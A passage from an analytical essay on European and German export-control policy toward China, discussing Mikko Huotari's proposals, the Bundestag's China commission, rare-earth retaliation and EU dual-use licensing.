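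Huotari's later proposals were more concrete. He wanted the Bundestag to require a regular "resilience audit" of Germany's dependencies, and he called for a European framework for screening outbound investments in highly sensitive sectors to close gaps in export controls. He also suggested enlarging the G7 to a G11 with Australia, India, South Korea and a full seat for the EU, partly to secure raw materials and pursue joint technology projects. He conceded that Washington might see this as a loss of American power and that India would be hard to integrate.

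The piece predates China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 and the American deals over the H20 and H200. Both make its warning about being caught in the middle more convincing. They are harder to reconcile with its hope of anchoring Europe's China policy in transatlantic cooperation, which depends on an American government whose controls serve security. In May 2025, Huotari and Max J. Zenglein published a further report on Germany's dilemma with China, listed in MERICS's *Germany-China*. Huotari has made no known statement on the MATCH Act or the EU's dual-use list.

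### The German commission

Germany has since created something close to Huotari's resilience audit. The Christian Democrats first proposed a commission on security-relevant economic relations with China while in opposition, and the April 2024 hearing dealt with that motion. Huotari, whom the Social Democrats had nominated as an expert, was lukewarm and, according to the Bundestag record, suggested that an approach not tied to one country could also work. But Huotari agreed that parliament knew too little, and doubted that anyone in the room could say whether Germany's dependence on Chinese raw materials had improved in the previous two years. Huotari did not think the government had kept its promise to analyse critical dependencies continuously.

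The economic affairs committee recommended rejecting the motion, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Wirtschaftsausschusses* (2024). After the change of government, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats jointly reintroduced it, and parliament approved it in November 2025. Table.Media's *Bundestag* (2025) reported that the Greens and business representatives wanted faster and more concrete action.

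The joint motion, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Kommission zur Überprüfung der sicherheitsrelevanten Wirtschaftsbeziehungen zwischen Deutschland und China* (2025), gives the commission a broad mandate covering supply chains, Chinese investment in infrastructure, research cooperation, German business abroad and export control instruments. For each proposal, the members must consider whether Germany or the EU should act. Thirteen organisations, including MERICS, SWP, the main industry federation (BDI) and the trade union confederation, each nominate one expert. The foreign and domestic intelligence services attend as permanent guests. The commission reports to the economic affairs committee every six months and to the whole Bundestag every year, and may keep some findings confidential.

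The commission first met in March 2026, initially without members of parliament, according to Table.Media's *German parliament* (2026). No report by the commission could be found, and on this timetable its first annual one is due by about March 2027. Under the motion, the commission should reach consensus where possible. Because it includes industry, unions and security specialists, its members will probably find it easier to agree on recommendations about data and monitoring than on new export restrictions.

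### Objections and replies

Europe may depend too heavily on American technology for a separate position to matter. European chip companies already expect to obey US controls whatever Brussels decides. Arcesati and Hmaidi, writing in Bartsch and colleagues, add that the problem now affects carmakers too. US rules on connected vehicles could keep Volkswagen from selling cars in America with software it develops jointly across China and Europe. Arcesati notes that if EU governments wanted to sell China more chipmaking machines, they would quickly run into US extraterritorial rules.

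These constraints prevent Europe from being much more lenient than the United States, but it can be stricter, which has become a real choice since Washington began selling exceptions for AI chips. Europe can also regain some authority by regulating exports itself, as the Netherlands did to a limited extent with ASML's older immersion machines. The reply is most convincing for technologies that Washington has not yet controlled.

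A more practical difficulty is that national governments grant export licences, and they disagree about China. Arcesati reports that Germany's licensed dual-use exports to China fell steadily in both number and value from 2021 to 2024. France issued about as many authorisations as before, but their value doubled between 2022 and 2024, to around 16% of all French exports to China, presumably because of aerospace sales. In January 2026 President Macron told the World Economic Forum that Europe needed more Chinese investment in some key sectors, partly "to transfer some technologies", according to MERICS's *China Europe 360°* (2026). Beijing takes advantage of such differences. *Dialogue from a position of strength* (2025), from the Polish state-funded institute OSW, describes how Beijing uses economic ties to set member states against one another.

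Huotari replied in 2024 that the European process should take priority where it conflicted with German interests. Huotari told the Bundestag committee that the German chancellor and the French president should strike the same tone, and that Germany should not repeat the dispute over Chinese solar panels a decade earlier, when Europe was divided. But Huotari was discussing tariffs on electric cars. Brussels controls trade policy but not export licensing, so an appeal to unity is weaker for export controls.

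A better reply is that governments can adopt the same rules without giving up their powers. Several have already done so for quantum computing and semiconductors, in an arrangement officials call "Wassenaar minus one". The Wassenaar Arrangement is the group of states that maintains the main international list of dual-use items, and the "minus one" is Russia, whose veto would otherwise block new entries. Arcesati and Hmaidi add that the EU as a whole will always have more leverage than any single member. That gives governments a good reason to unite but hardly shows that they will, and this objection remains the most serious obstacle to Huotari's plan.

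There is also a case for following Washington. Europe relies on American forces to deter Russia, and Liana Fix and Abigaël Vasselier write in their chapter of Bartsch and colleagues that Washington expects Europeans to align with its China policy and spend more on their own defence. Allies that match American controls can also gain exemptions from the direct product rules. A country that fears losing its military protection may think keeping it is worth losing some chip sales.

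Huotari accepts a good part of this, as his rejection of equidistance shows. The disagreement is over whether Europe should bring its own list to the negotiation. Close alignment works well if the stronger partner has a stable policy and a clear purpose, and since 2025 Washington has had neither on AI chips. Following Washington does not guarantee good treatment, either. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Merz's China Policy* lists American pressure over Greenland among the factors that have complicated Germany's efforts to de-risk from China. Still, Europe's military dependence on the United States would weaken its position in any dispute over controls.

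Industry's main worry is retaliation. China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 covered samarium, which aerospace companies need, and terbium, which is used in naval sonar. Arcesati and Gunter, in *China’s multi-purpose export controls raise pressure on Europe to derisk*, describe disrupted supply chains worldwide. MERICS's *EU Industrial Accelerator Act + Critical materials + Platform exports* considers a substantially lower reliance on China unlikely before the 2030s, and expects Beijing to respond to any attempt to diversify by tightening its control. At the 2024 hearing, the trade economist Julian Hinz presented a worst-case estimate: a sudden break between the West and a bloc around China and Russia would cut German output by about 5% in the short run, or 6% if companies could hardly replace the missing goods. That would be a recession on the scale of the financial crisis, but Hinz did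 not consider it catastrophic, and tighter licensing of a few technologies would cost far less.

The strongest point in Huotari's favour is that restraint did not protect Europe. China imposed its rare-earth controls in response to American tariffs, but they hit European factories anyway. Europe also has leverage of its own. Hinz told the Bundestag committee that China depends more on Germany than Germany does on China, and *Europeans don't need to be afraid of China* (2026), published by the EU's own foreign-policy institute, EUISS, also argues that Europe has more leverage than it thinks. But dependence across a whole economy is a poor guide to what happens in a crisis, when a missing magnet can stop a production line within weeks. That is a reason for Europe to build up stocks and alternative suppliers before it adds many controls.

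Industry also disputes whether some of the new instruments are necessary. Friedolin Strack of the BDI told the same hearing that German export controls already cover technology that companies send to their own Chinese subsidiaries. He added that around 90% of German investment in China was direct investment by industry, which firms must report to the central bank, so outbound screening would add little. This argument is fairly persuasive for large German manufacturers, but it does not address investment funds elsewhere in the EU, and a duty to report an investment gives a government no power to stop it.

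### What the EU has done so far

The EU has moved towards Huotari's position on which goods to control, but much less on decisions about individual sales. Its dual-use list sets out the items that need a licence for export from any member state. The Commission added quantum computers and several kinds of chipmaking equipment in September 2025 and updated the list again in September 2026. These changes are close to the sharper controls on emerging technologies that Huotari and Stec had asked for. But national authorities still decide on each licence application, and two governments can reach different decisions about similar machines.

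It is hard to establish how strict those authorities are. Arcesati cites Commission data showing that licence refusals affected 0.03% of the EU's exports to the world in 2022, and concludes that even cautious governments approve far more than they refuse. But most exports need no licence, so refusals would likely affect only a tiny share of the total even under a strict system. The share of licence applications for exports to China that each government rejects would be better evidence.

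Huotari's colleagues have gone further than he has in saying what should come next. Arcesati and Hmaidi want a common export control strategy, new forums in which member states can coordinate, and more technical expertise in government. Writing in Bartsch and colleagues, they call de-risking "an empty phrase" without a clear assessment of the risks. Arcesati sees room for stricter licensing but opposes using it as a bargaining chip. She argues that loosening controls to obtain rare earths would trade away security, and that tightening them merely to pressure Beijing would continue the cycle that has already discredited American and Chinese controls.

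Arcesati would rather use access to the European market as leverage. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law against economic blackmail, allows countermeasures such as duties and quotas on Chinese goods. Brussels has strong powers over such measures, so a response would depend less on 27 licensing authorities. At the end of 2025, Arcesati still doubted that politicians would be brave enough to use the law, but the mood has hardened since then. In a single week of October 2026, Germany and France said that the Commission should have the power to cut trading partners off from the single market, according to chinaobservers' *The EU's Chinese October* (2026). Such a power would make retaliation against Europe more costly, but member states would still have to agree on which technology to withhold from China.
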